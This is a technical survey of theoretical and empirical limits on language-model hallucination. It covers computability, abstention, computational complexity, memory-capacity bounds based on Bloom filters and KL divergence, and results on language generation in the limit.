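Suzuki and colleagues showed that a model can err on infinitely many inputs and still err very rarely in use. They chose a setting that favours negative results. Each input has a set of acceptable answers, which can be any non-empty set. Where mathematics can't settle a question, the acceptable answer can be a statement that it can't. The assignment of acceptable answers to inputs need not be computable, which lets them strengthen the negative result of Xu and colleagues by showing that a single assignment can make every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute such an assignment, because that program would be a model without errors.

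Even in this setting, enough training data can bring the probability of an error below any chosen level ε. The theorem requires that the training questions come independently from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that the training answers are acceptable. The second requirement is strong, but Suzuki and colleagues note that it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable.

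Their algorithm, Rote Memorizer, stores every training question with its answer. It repeats the stored answer when the same question comes up and outputs an empty string for any other question. To see why it works, choose a length n so large that longer questions make up less than ε/2 of all use, and let k be the number of possible strings of up to n characters. Now set aside the rarest of these strings, as many as fit within another ε/2 of use. Each remaining string has a probability of at least ε/(2k), so the chance that m training examples all miss it is at most e^(−mε/2k). There are at most k such strings, which means that the chance of missing any of them is at most k times as large. This is no more than a small number η if

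m ≥ (2k/ε) × ln(k/η)

However, k grows exponentially with n. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 15 million strings of up to 5 characters, and the formula gives 63 billion training examples when ε and η are both 1%. For strings of up to 10 characters, it gives about 1.6 billion billion, and most questions are longer than that.

A better algorithm can't avoid errors on questions missing from its training data unless it exploits some pattern in the true answers. Suppose users are equally likely to ask any of 2m questions, and the model has m training examples. At least half the questions are then missing from its training data. If the true answers can be anything, the known answers don't help predict the missing ones, and a guess among unlimited possible answers is almost certain to be wrong. The expected error rate in the worst case is therefore at least 50%.

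Real questions have regularities, so a model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen every sum. Suzuki and colleagues therefore warn against reading their formula as the amount of data a practical model needs. They conclude that when false statements cause trouble, they come from the data or the algorithm, including limits on its computing time, and not from diagonalization. This seems right for ordinary use, but a low probability of error on typical questions doesn't protect against someone who searches for questions the model gets wrong.

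Suzuki and colleagues count an empty string as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable output, even though it asserts nothing. If an empty string counts as abstention instead, Rote Memorizer never outputs a falsehood, and more training data only increases its coverage.

### What abstention costs

Imamura proves limits on the coverage of an error-free system for undecidable kinds of question. Turing's argument implies that a system that must answer "yes" or "no" to every such question will get some wrong. An error-free system that can abstain must leave some unanswered.

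Arithmetic provides an example. Assume that one of the standard sets of axioms for whole numbers with addition and multiplication is consistent. Some sentences are provable from the axioms, such as the statement that there are infinitely many primes. Others are refutable, which means that their negations are provable. Gödel showed that some sentences are neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, whatever it does with the rest. Logicians call these two sets computably inseparable. A program that always finishes and never answers incorrectly must therefore abstain on some sentences that the axioms settle.

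To see why, suppose a program F answered all these sentences correctly. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence R that is provably equivalent to "F does not answer yes to R". The axioms can also prove the result of any computation that finishes.

- If F answers "yes" to R, the axioms prove that it does. They therefore refute R, and F should have answered "no".
- If F answers "no" or abstains, the axioms prove that it does not answer "yes". They therefore prove R, and F should have answered "yes".

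F therefore fails on a sentence that the axioms prove or refute. An error-free program must abstain on infinitely many such sentences, because a lookup table could supply the answers if there were only finitely many.

A program that goes through all possible proofs one by one will eventually settle every sentence that can be proved or refuted, but it will run forever on the others. Imamura points out this possibility, and shows that even programs that may run forever face the same obstacle with more complicated pairs of sets. For provable and refutable sentences, the limit comes from the need to stop, because any system with a deadline must sometimes give up on a sentence that it could have settled later.

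Some simpler theories do not have this obstacle. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the elementary algebra of real numbers are both decidable, so a program can determine whether any sentence in them is true.

### Tasks that take too long

A program that can settle every sentence may still take too long to be useful. In Presburger arithmetic, the hardest sentences of length n take any program at least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a positive constant. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the tasks that models with limited running time must sometimes get wrong. They also list the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program solves every case of this problem.

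Their simplest example is to list every string of a given length using only the letters a and b. Each extra letter doubles the number of strings, so a polynomial-time model can't write out the list for all lengths. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they gave this task to five models and told them to answer directly, without writing a script. A model passed a length if it succeeded in any of three attempts. Llama 2 failed at length 3, which has 8 strings. Two versions of GPT-4 passed length 6 but failed at length 7, which has 128 strings and 896 letters in total.

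These failures have little to do with exponential growth. The newer GPT-4 could handle 128,000 tokens, far more than a list of 896 letters requires. The models also couldn't reliably return the fifth character of a 256-character string after seeing five examples, though this takes hardly any computation. Xu and colleagues take this second result as a sign that the models were still short of their theoretical limits, and the failed lists are probably another sign.

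A transformer makes one pass through its network for each token it generates. If the text so far has N tokens, each represented by d numbers, comparing every token with every other takes about N² × d operations. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a model will therefore "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task that needs more operations than this, such as one that takes n³ steps for an input of size n. They rely on the time-hierarchy theorem, by which some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one.

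The theorem is sound, but their examples don't support the conclusion well:

- **Multiplying matrices.** The school method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. But writing out the matrices takes at least 2n² tokens, so a single pass already performs about 4n⁴ × d operations.
- **Counting strings.** Listing all strings of length k from n symbols takes about n^k steps. Sikka and Sikka also include the question of how many there are, which needs only the formula n^k.
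- **Finding the shortest route.** They point out that checking a route through 20 cities against every alternative means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. A standard method, dynamic programming, finds the shortest route in about 420 million steps. By their own measurement, a small Llama model performs 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt.

A more basic problem is that N² × d is the amount of computation in one pass, while a model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, because each pass does the same limited amount of computation and the token budget is far too small for many tasks. They are right about the budget when the number of steps grows exponentially, since it soon exceeds any realistic budget. But a longer answer may be enough for a task that takes n³ steps. They also accept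 that several models working together can do more than one model can.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer is limited in how it can arrange its operations as well as in how many it can perform. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies questions that require two lookups in a row. For example, a prompt might state that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771, and then ask for the birthday of Frédéric's father. The paper cites a case in which a model got this question wrong even though both facts were in the prompt.

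Suppose a prompt names the mothers of n people, gives each mother's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. A transformer consists of layers, and in each layer a token receives weighted averages of information from the other tokens. In a single layer, the weights for the question can depend on the name "John" but not on his mother's name, because the layer has not yet looked it up. To answer in one layer, the averages would therefore have to carry every mother's profession.

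Peng and colleagues calculate how much they can carry. A layer has H attention heads, each of which takes its own average. From the sentences about professions, each head passes on d numbers and one total, all with a precision of p bits, which makes H(d + 1)p bits altogether. A random table that assigns one of n professions to each of n mothers takes n log₂ n bits. If the table is larger than what the heads can carry, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least

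(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

With 32 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, the heads carry about 66,000 bits, so the bound guarantees errors only when the table has more than about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries, the layer is wrong at least 17% of the time. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to one layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer.

Actual language models have many layers, so one layer can find John's mother and a later one can find her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound breaks down for multiple layers. A model can also write down the mother's name and then look up her profession in a later pass. Writing down intermediate answers helps less when one layer has to follow a long chain of lookups, because the number of steps it must write grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

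Peng and colleagues' result for models with many layers depends on unproved conjectures. They show that a computer can carry out one pass over N tokens with working memory proportional to only log N, by recomputing intermediate values as needed. Complexity theorists conjecture that some problems require more memory than this, such as deciding whether any series of permitted steps leads from a given starting point to a given goal. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all such problems in one pass once the prompts are long enough. This fits experiments by other researchers in which accuracy fell quickly as tasks required more sequential steps. The theorem does not determine how long a prompt has to be before errors begin, and Peng and colleagues describe results of this kind as "mere warnings".

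### Long reasoning, code and ordinary questions

The memory argument applies only to a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can reread it, so the text serves as extra memory, and each new token adds another pass. If the model can also run code, it can use an ordinary program for long calculations. For example, a script of a few lines can print the 128 strings that GPT-4 could not list. The table shows what remains of each limit.

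| Limit | If the model reasons at length | If it runs code | If it can abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth built to contradict models (Xu and colleagues) | Remains | Remains | Applies to the unseen questions it answers |
| Halting problem | Remains | Remains | Limits coverage, forces no error |
| Provable and refutable sentences (Imamura) | Remains | Remains | Limits coverage, forces no error |
| Tasks with exponential running time | Remains for large cases | Remains for larger cases | Limits coverage, forces no error |
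| Single pass (Peng and colleagues) | Mostly disappears | Disappears | Limits coverage, forces no error |

Giving a model a code interpreter doesn't remove the limits set by computability, because the two together are still a program. A search engine or database, by contrast, can supply facts about the world, and Xu and colleagues write that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with such outside knowledge. They also observe that abstention isn't a complete defence in their setting. Whenever a model answers a question outside its training data, some possible truth f makes that answer wrong, though there may be good reason to think that f isn't the actual truth.

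The limits from computability all concern infinite families of questions. For any finite set, such as all questions of up to 1,000 characters, there is a program that contains a table of acceptable answers. Nobody could compile this table, but its existence means that computability alone doesn't force an error on any of those questions. Most everyday questions, about a birthday, a court case or the dose of a medicine, also take little computation once the facts are available, so computational limits don't explain why a model gets them wrong.

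Computational limits matter more to people who use models to verify software, prove theorems or find the best schedule. Even there, the cases people care about may be much easier than the worst ones. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,328 C programs from a software-verification competition and asked whether each would stop on all inputs, allowing "unknown" as an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for those that may run forever. The F1 score, which is at most 1, combines the share of a model's verdicts that are correct with the share of the relevant programs that it identifies. The score counts "unknown" as a mistake, but GPT-5 gave that answer only 0.5% of the time.

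The competition's scoring penalises errors heavily. A correct "stops" earns 2 points and "unknown" earns none, while answering "stops" for a program that loops forever loses 32. Sultan and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers for each program and recording "unknown" if the definite verdicts disagreed. This raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, from −5,145 to 546. With the same procedure, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third against the competition's specialised tools, and GPT-5 still gave a definite verdict on about 97% of the programs.

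The models were much worse at justifying their verdicts. For a program that may run forever, they also had to describe an endless path through it in a form that a separate program could check. Only 41% of GPT-5's correct verdicts on such programs came with a description that passed, so a user would have to take the rest on trust.

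## Limits from finite memory

A language model stores what it has learned in a limited number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Guo and Li prove that this limit can lead to false statements even when the training text contains every true fact and the model is allowed to decline to answer. The calibration-based lower bound does not cover this case.

Guo and Li's theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers. It assumes a huge set of plausible claims, a few of which, picked at random, are true. After training on the true claims, the model gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be one of them. If the scores separated the true claims perfectly from the rest, the model could state the true ones and decline the others. Guo and Li ask how much memory this separation requires.

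### Bloom filters

In 1970, Burton Bloom described a compact way to store such a list. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program uses several hash functions to turn it into random-looking positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program works out its positions and accepts the item if all of those bits are 1. Every item on the list passes, but so does any other item whose bits have all been set already. A shorter row saves memory but produces more of these false positives.

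In Guo and Li's framing, a language model is a filter of this kind, and a hallucination is a false claim that passes. The least memory that any such filter needs follows from a counting argument. Suppose it accepts every fact and a share ε of the non-facts. The contents of its memory determine which claims it accepts, and a random list of n facts falls entirely among those with probability of about εⁿ. A memory of b bits can have 2^b different contents. If nearly every possible list is to have some contents that accept all of it, 2^b must be at least about 1/εⁿ, which means that each fact needs at least

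log₂(1/ε) bits

Limiting the share of non-facts accepted to 1% therefore requires 6.6 bits of memory per fact, and limiting it to one in a million requires 19.9. Each extra bit per fact halves the share of non-facts accepted.

A model with a small ε can still accept more false claims than true ones. Each person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, so a model that accepts 1% of them accepts 3.64 wrong dates for each correct one, and only 22% of the dates it accepts are correct. For most accepted dates to be correct, ε must be below 1/364, or 0.27%, which by the formula requires about 8.5 bits of memory per person.

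This is also the memory needed to write the date down, since log₂ 365 is about 8.5. The formula assumes that facts are a vanishingly small share of plausible claims, and it overstates the memory needed when storing the facts exactly would take less. It fits court cases and serial numbers better than birthdays. Recording a random set of 10,000 13-digit numbers exactly takes about 31 bits per number, so the formula is a good guide for them until ε is close to one in a billion.

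### The general theorem

A model's scores can take many values, so Guo and Li need a measure of how well the scores separate facts from non-facts. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take the score of a fact, and ask how many times more often facts receive that score than non-facts do. The KL divergence is the average of the base-2 logarithm of this ratio over all facts:

KL = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

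Here P(x) is the share of facts with score x, and Q(x) is the share of non-facts with that score. If facts and non-facts receive the same scores equally often, the divergence is 0. If 90% of facts and 10% of non-facts score high, and the rest score low, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9), or about 2.5 bits.

By the theorem, the memory needed per fact is the smallest KL divergence compatible with the accepted error levels. No method can use less, and some method comes arbitrarily close, as the number of facts grows and their share of all plausible claims shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, every fact and a share ε of non-facts pass, so the ratio is always 1/ε and the theorem again gives log₂(1/ε).

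### Why the best scores are confidently wrong

Guo and Li study a model with limited memory whose training penalizes a fact with score x by −ln x and a non-fact by −ln(1 − x), the usual loss for yes-or-no judgements. They show that the best such model gives every fact the same high score, instead of giving many claims middling scores. It gives most non-facts a score of 0 and gives the remaining share, q, exactly the same score as the facts.

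If only non-facts received a particular score, the model could lower that score to 0 and reduce its loss without using more memory. Non-facts therefore either score 0 or share a score with facts. The model cannot give a fact a score of 0 without incurring an infinite penalty. Guo and Li prove that a single shared score is better than several, and that the memory needed per fact is log₂(1/q), where q is the fraction of non-facts that share the score. With 3.3 bits per fact, 10% of non-facts are indistinguishable from facts.

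The shared score depends on the mix of claims in training. If facts and non-facts count equally, the best score is 1/(1 + q), which is 0.91 for q = 10%. But if a model trained on birthdays in their natural proportions, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, only 2.7% of the claims in the shared group would be true, and the best score would be 0.027. The model would then be properly unsure and could decline every claim in the group, but it would lose all the facts as well. The training mix therefore explains why a model is confident about claims it lacks the memory to tell apart.

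### Moving the threshold

Developers often have a model state only claims whose score exceeds a threshold. For the model just described, any threshold that removes the false claims in the shared group also removes the facts in it. In less extreme cases, raising the threshold removes some false claims and some facts.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* gives a limit on this trade. If a model has R bits of information per fact and accepts a share α of the facts, then the share of non-facts it accepts is at least

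2^(−(R + h(α))/α), where h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

The table shows this minimum for three amounts of memory.

| Facts accepted | 3.3 bits per fact | 6.6 bits per fact | 10 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 19 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4 million |

Forgetting half the facts helps so much because it leaves twice the memory for each of the others. However, a model reaches these figures only if it allocated its memory this way during training. Raising the threshold afterward doesn't move memory from one fact to another, so the result may be much worse. Guo and Li point out that the limit also covers elaborate verification procedures that end in a single score, as long as they add no outside information.

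They conclude that a model can't avoid hallucinations entirely unless it rejects everything or has unlimited memory. This holds when the set of plausible claims grows without limit, but any actual set is finite. A program with about 3.5 bits of memory for each of the 10,000 numbers could store 1,000 of them exactly, forget the rest and never accept a false one. A model with finite memory must therefore either forget facts or accept false claims, and the usual training loss favours accepting false claims.

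### Experiments on strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction using 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the facts. They trained small transformers with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters to score the facts high and all other strings low. Each round of training used all the facts and an equal number of fresh non-facts. A visible share of the non-facts received the same high scores as the facts. For the errors the models made, the KL divergence between their scores was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum.

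Giving facts more weight in the loss made the models recall them better but accept many more non-facts. In one pair of runs, quadrupling the weight reduced the theoretical minimum for the observed errors from 1.61 to 1.31 bits per fact. In an ideal model, that corresponds to accepting 40% of non-facts instead of 33%. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasize rejecting non-facts in training. The theory remained reasonably accurate when facts were less rare. The divergence was 12–20% above the minimum when facts made up 0.3% or 3% of all strings, and 40–45% above it when they made up 30%.

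In a second set of experiments, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits. In all twelve runs the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, and the model did no better on the real ISBNs than on the random numbers. Pretraining made the model learn faster, but it didn't reduce the memory each fact needed.

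In one of the ISBN runs, the model stored about 3.4 bits per book. With that much memory, even an ideal filter that accepted every real ISBN on the list would accept about 9% of the false ones. These results are good evidence that trained networks come close to the predicted trade-off. But the models only scored claims that the experimenters supplied, and their training weighted facts far more heavily than their natural share, so the figures don't indicate how often a chatbot would make up an ISBN.

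### Storing an answer and recognizing a question

Other researchers have described false statements as the result of lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, as a JPEG image does. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) consider questions with K equally likely answers each. Storing an answer exactly takes log₂ K bits, or 3.3 bits for ten possible answers. A model with less memory than this per question must get some questions wrong, even if it saw all the answers in training. With 160 bits for 500 facts with ten possible answers each, it gets at least 65% of them wrong.

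To test this, Wang and colleagues used LoRA to teach models random pairings of made-up names and digits. The models recalled the pairings well when there were few of them. As the number grew, errors on pairings from the training data rose towards the 90% expected from guessing. When LoRA had more parameters to train, it took more pairings for errors to rise. The models failed on paraphrased questions before they failed on direct ones, so a model can store a fact well enough to answer one wording of a question but not another.

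In this model, the errors come from having to answer. With 4.3 bits of memory per birthday, half of what exact storage takes, a language model that always gives a date is wrong at least 39% of the time. With the same memory, it could store the birthdays of everyone whose name falls in the first half of the alphabet, decline to answer about the rest, and make no errors.

That works only if every question is about someone on the original list. If people also ask about strangers, the model has to distinguish them from the people whose birthdays it has stored, which is Guo and Li's problem applied to names. With about 10 bits per stored person, the model would mistake only one stranger in 1,000 for someone on the list. Storing the date as well brings the total to 18.5 bits per person, so a model that abstains well needs roughly twice the memory of one that only stores the dates.

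### How much memory large models have

Large models seem to have plenty of room to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), some earlier studies trained their models too little to reach full capacity on larger datasets.

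*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) counts about 47.6 bits in each of these biographies, excluding the name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 290 million of them. A model with a trillion parameters could hold 100 billion facts at 20 bits each, and 20 bits per fact is enough to limit the share of non-facts it accepts to about one in a million.

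Actual training uses this capacity much less efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storage fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. It fell by another factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text was useless as well, which would leave the 7-billion-parameter model room for about 7 million biographies. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks its source, reduced this further loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. This suggests that much of the shortage comes from how models learn rather than from their size.

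Guo and Li argue that little memory is left for arbitrary facts, because training favours patterns that improve many predictions, such as grammar. They cite experiments from *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) on 400,000 made-up profiles. For people who appeared four times in training, the largest model (about 253 million parameters) was right about 40% of the time, while one with 7.2 million parameters wrote fluent sentences but invented almost everything in them.

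Rules also take up memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* trained transformers on family-style relations, where one fact can follow from two others (for example, a father's mother is a grandmother). When the number of facts was held constant, models of a given size accepted more false claims if there were more rules to learn, and larger models were less affected. Models also use some memory to store facts they could derive. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), models that memorized two companies' longitudes seemed to store the difference between those longitudes as if it were an unrelated fact.

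The best evidence from large models comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which Li (2026) tested 201 models on increasingly obscure questions. Among 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models of a given size did not do measurably better than older ones. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. This fits a memory limit, but it would also happen if larger models needed fewer repetitions to learn a fact. Li gave wrong answers and refusals the same score, so the results don't show how often the models made something up.

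Nobody has measured how many bits a deployed model uses to store a given kind of fact, and without that number Guo and Li's theorem does not give an error rate. Because each extra bit halves the share of false claims that pass as true, the minimum error rate could be substantial for facts stored in few bits and negligible for those stored in many.

### Memory outside the model

Retrieval lets a model look things up while it answers, which removes the memory shortage for any facts that someone has collected. Guo and Li's 10,000 ISBNs take about 130 kilobytes as plain text, and a program that accepts only numbers in that file never accepts a false one. The theorem still applies to the model and the file together, but the file uses far more than the roughly 31 bits per number that exact storage requires.

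The system can still fail if the file is incomplete, or if the model doesn't consult it or misreads it. Wang and colleagues gave models long lists of facts in the prompt and asked a reworded question about one near the middle. Errors increased with the length of the list, although the list always contained the answer.

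## The trade-off between breadth and accuracy

A model can avoid stating falsehoods by only repeating facts from a reliable file, but people also want language models to write new things. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) show that an algorithm that has seen only valid examples can learn to produce new ones without error. They make no assumptions about probabilities, so calibration plays no part. However, the algorithm may have to give up breadth, the range of valid things it can produce.

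### Generating without identifying

In this theory, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements, and the strings in it are called valid. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates that the algorithm knows. The adversary shows the algorithm valid strings one at a time and eventually shows all of them. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string it has not yet seen, without being told whether that string is valid. It succeeds if only finitely many of its outputs are invalid.

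*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses an illustration in which the strings are whole numbers. The candidates are "all whole numbers", including the negative ones, and "i and above" for every whole number i. Every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6, 7, 8 and so on, so if the first example is 5, the algorithm can output ever larger numbers and never make an error.

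The algorithm may still never learn which language is the true one. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, for many simple families of languages, no algorithm can identify the true language from valid examples alone, and this family shows why. The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2 and continues upward. These examples fit "0 and above", so a successful algorithm must eventually name that language. Once it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upward until the algorithm names "−1 and above", then shows −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", but the algorithm has named a wrong language infinitely often.

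Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, unlike identification, is possible for every countable family, one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The languages that computer programs can define form such a family. At each step, their algorithm searches a longer stretch of the list and discards candidates that don't contain every example. A remaining candidate is critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so, because the examples rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it. Each critical candidate lies inside the ones before it, so from then on the last one found is the true language or a part of it, and all its strings are valid.

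That last candidate may be a very small part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, a fault in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

### When a generator cannot be both valid and broad

A generator has full breadth if it can output every valid string it has not yet seen. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that, for any family whose languages no algorithm can identify, no generator in a large class can be both valid and fully broad. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time, even if it uses a code interpreter. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the theorem to all generators. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proves that full breadth requires a condition known to be necessary for identification.

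The adversary can use the same trick in the number family. It first shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. A valid and broad generator must at some point have a range of exactly "0 and above", apart from the numbers already shown. The adversary then shows −1, waits until the range is "−1 and above", and continues downward. All integers turn out to be valid, but at infinitely many steps the generator's range excluded infinitely many of them. If the generator had kept the negative numbers in its range to avoid this, it could have output falsehoods whenever the true language was "0 and above".

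Kalavasis and colleagues also worked out what happens if a generator may omit some valid strings or include some false ones:

| | No false strings in range | Finitely many | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits no valid string | Identifiable families only | Families meeting a weaker condition | Every countable family |
| Omits finitely many | Families meeting a weaker condition | Families meeting a weaker condition | Every countable family |
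| Keeps infinitely many valid strings | Every countable family | Every countable family | Every countable family |

The weaker condition allows some confusion between languages that differ by only finitely many strings. An example is the family containing "all positive whole numbers" and every language that leaves out just one of them. The threshold family of numbers doesn't meet this condition, because "0 and above" lacks infinitely many of the whole numbers. The right-hand column is easy to achieve, since a generator that can output anything omits nothing.

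A generator can achieve both breadth and accuracy if it also sees examples of invalid strings. Suppose the adversary must eventually show every invalid number, labelled as such. The generator can then assume that all whole numbers are valid until it sees an invalid one. If it learns that −1 is invalid and 0 is valid, it knows that the language is "0 and above". *On the Limits of Language Generation* extends this result to every countable family and presents it as evidence for the value of human feedback in post-training.

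The theorem also holds when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. But it doesn't set a minimum error rate, because a single missing valid string counts as a failure of breadth, and a single false string that the model could produce counts as a failure of validity, however improbable it is.

### How much breadth an accurate generator can keep

Density is a more informative measure. Put the valid strings in a fixed order, take the first n, and count the share that the generator ever outputs. The lower density is the lowest value that this share keeps coming arbitrarily close to as n grows. It can be zero for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives another algorithm that eventually stops making errors and always has a lower density of at least 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification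 From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raises this guarantee to 1/2.

No algorithm can guarantee a density above 1/2, because the adversary can show about half the strings before the algorithm outputs them, and the algorithm is not allowed to repeat examples. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) prove in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* that if even a small fixed share of outputs may be repeats, an algorithm can reach a density of 1 and still make only finitely many errors.

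This is consistent with the theorem about full breadth, because density counts everything a generator outputs as new examples keep arriving, while full breadth concerns what it can output at one moment. A released model whose training has stopped is closer to the full-breadth case.

Strauss and colleagues also consider an adversary who permanently withholds some valid strings. Suppose every integer is valid but the examples are only 0, 1, 2 and so on. These examples fit "0 and above" equally well, so a generator that must eventually stop making errors can output only finitely many negative numbers. A generator that outputs the next negative number at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a number from 0 up at all other steps, will eventually output every negative number. If the true language is "0 and above", this second generator makes only 20 errors in the first million steps, and its error rate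 tends to zero.

For countable families in general, Strauss and colleagues prove that such sparse errors can greatly increase breadth. If the examples cover a steady 1% of the language, the best guarantee they cite for algorithms that eventually stop making errors is a density of 0.5%, while their algorithm with sparse errors guarantees 99%.

The generator in the number example guesses so rarely, however, that it doesn't reach its twentieth negative number until step 524,288. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) therefore rank strings by importance and count one only if the generator outputs it before a deadline that depends on its rank. They prove that, for some families, a generator that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero, whatever the deadlines.

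An example that shows why ranks the whole numbers 0, −1, 1, −2, −3, 2, −4, −5, −6, 3 and so on, so that positive numbers become increasingly rare. The adversary shows only numbers that are −1 or greater until the generator stops guessing lower ones. It then waits until the deadlines for a great many negative numbers have passed before showing −2, and repeats the process, so the generator misses nearly all the numbers that matter.

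If errors may continue at a rate that tends to zero, a generator can reach the maximum density of 1/2 whenever deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. If the string of rank i is due by step i², for example, Ganju and colleagues' bound implies that the number of errors by step t must grow at least about as fast as √t in the worst case. That is on the order of 1,000 errors in a million steps, or 0.1%. With deadlines proportional to rank, even a vanishing error rate is not enough to reach a density of 1/2. These results are the strongest argument for tolerating some errors, but they concern families chosen to make generation hard, and the error rates still tend to zero.

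### Families that force a positive error rate

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, show that some uncountable families force a lasting error rate. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a family for which β is the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve. For every pairing of such a rate with a density from 0 to 1/2, they also find a family for which that density is the most any algorithm can guarantee, however many errors it makes. In the most extreme case, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

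Errors can be unavoidable when a family is uncountable, meaning that no numbered list can include all its members. Suppose there are infinitely many coins, each of which has landed heads or tails at random, and a string is valid if it correctly describes one coin. The possible sequences of results form an uncountable family. A generator that has to describe a coin it hasn't seen will be wrong half the time, no matter how many other coins it has seen.

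Coins of this kind are like the arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. In a countable family, the language's place on the list determines every fact, so enough examples can let a generator infer facts it hasn't seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result therefore applies to text governed by rules and gives little reason to expect accuracy about arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays. Panigrahi and colleagues' hierarchy shows that every error rate is possible in principle, but it doesn't establish which rate applies to actual language.

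### New statements and false ones

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava return to Kalai and Vempala's setting, where a model trains on a finite sample of true claims. They define the innovation rate as the probability that the model outputs a statement absent from its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

Here K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of statements absent from the training data. All absent statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K are true, so each is true with probability at most K/|U|. The share of the model's new statements that are true is therefore at most K/|U| on average. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ.

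Suppose 20% of a model's statements are new, and there are a million absent statements for every true one. With 99% confidence, at least 19.998% of its statements are false. If there are only 1,000 absent statements for every true one, the minimum falls to 18%.

The bound doesn't require calibration, so making a model miscalibrated doesn't avoid it unless the model also says fewer new things. It also drops Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all claims absent from the training set have the same expected probability of appearing in future text. Without that assumption, their own bound subtracts a term that grows with the training set. With a million absent claims for every true one and 100 million documents, that term is far above 100% at 99% confidence, so their bound guarantees nothing.

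Das and Srivastava keep the more doubtful assumption that all absent claims are equally likely to be true. In the number family, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm produces only new outputs, an innovation rate of 100%, yet it eventually stops making errors. This is possible because seeing 5 guarantees that 6 is valid, and the assumption rules out such guarantees. The definition of truth is also narrow. A statement counts as true only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a correct sum that the source would never produce counts as a hallucination.

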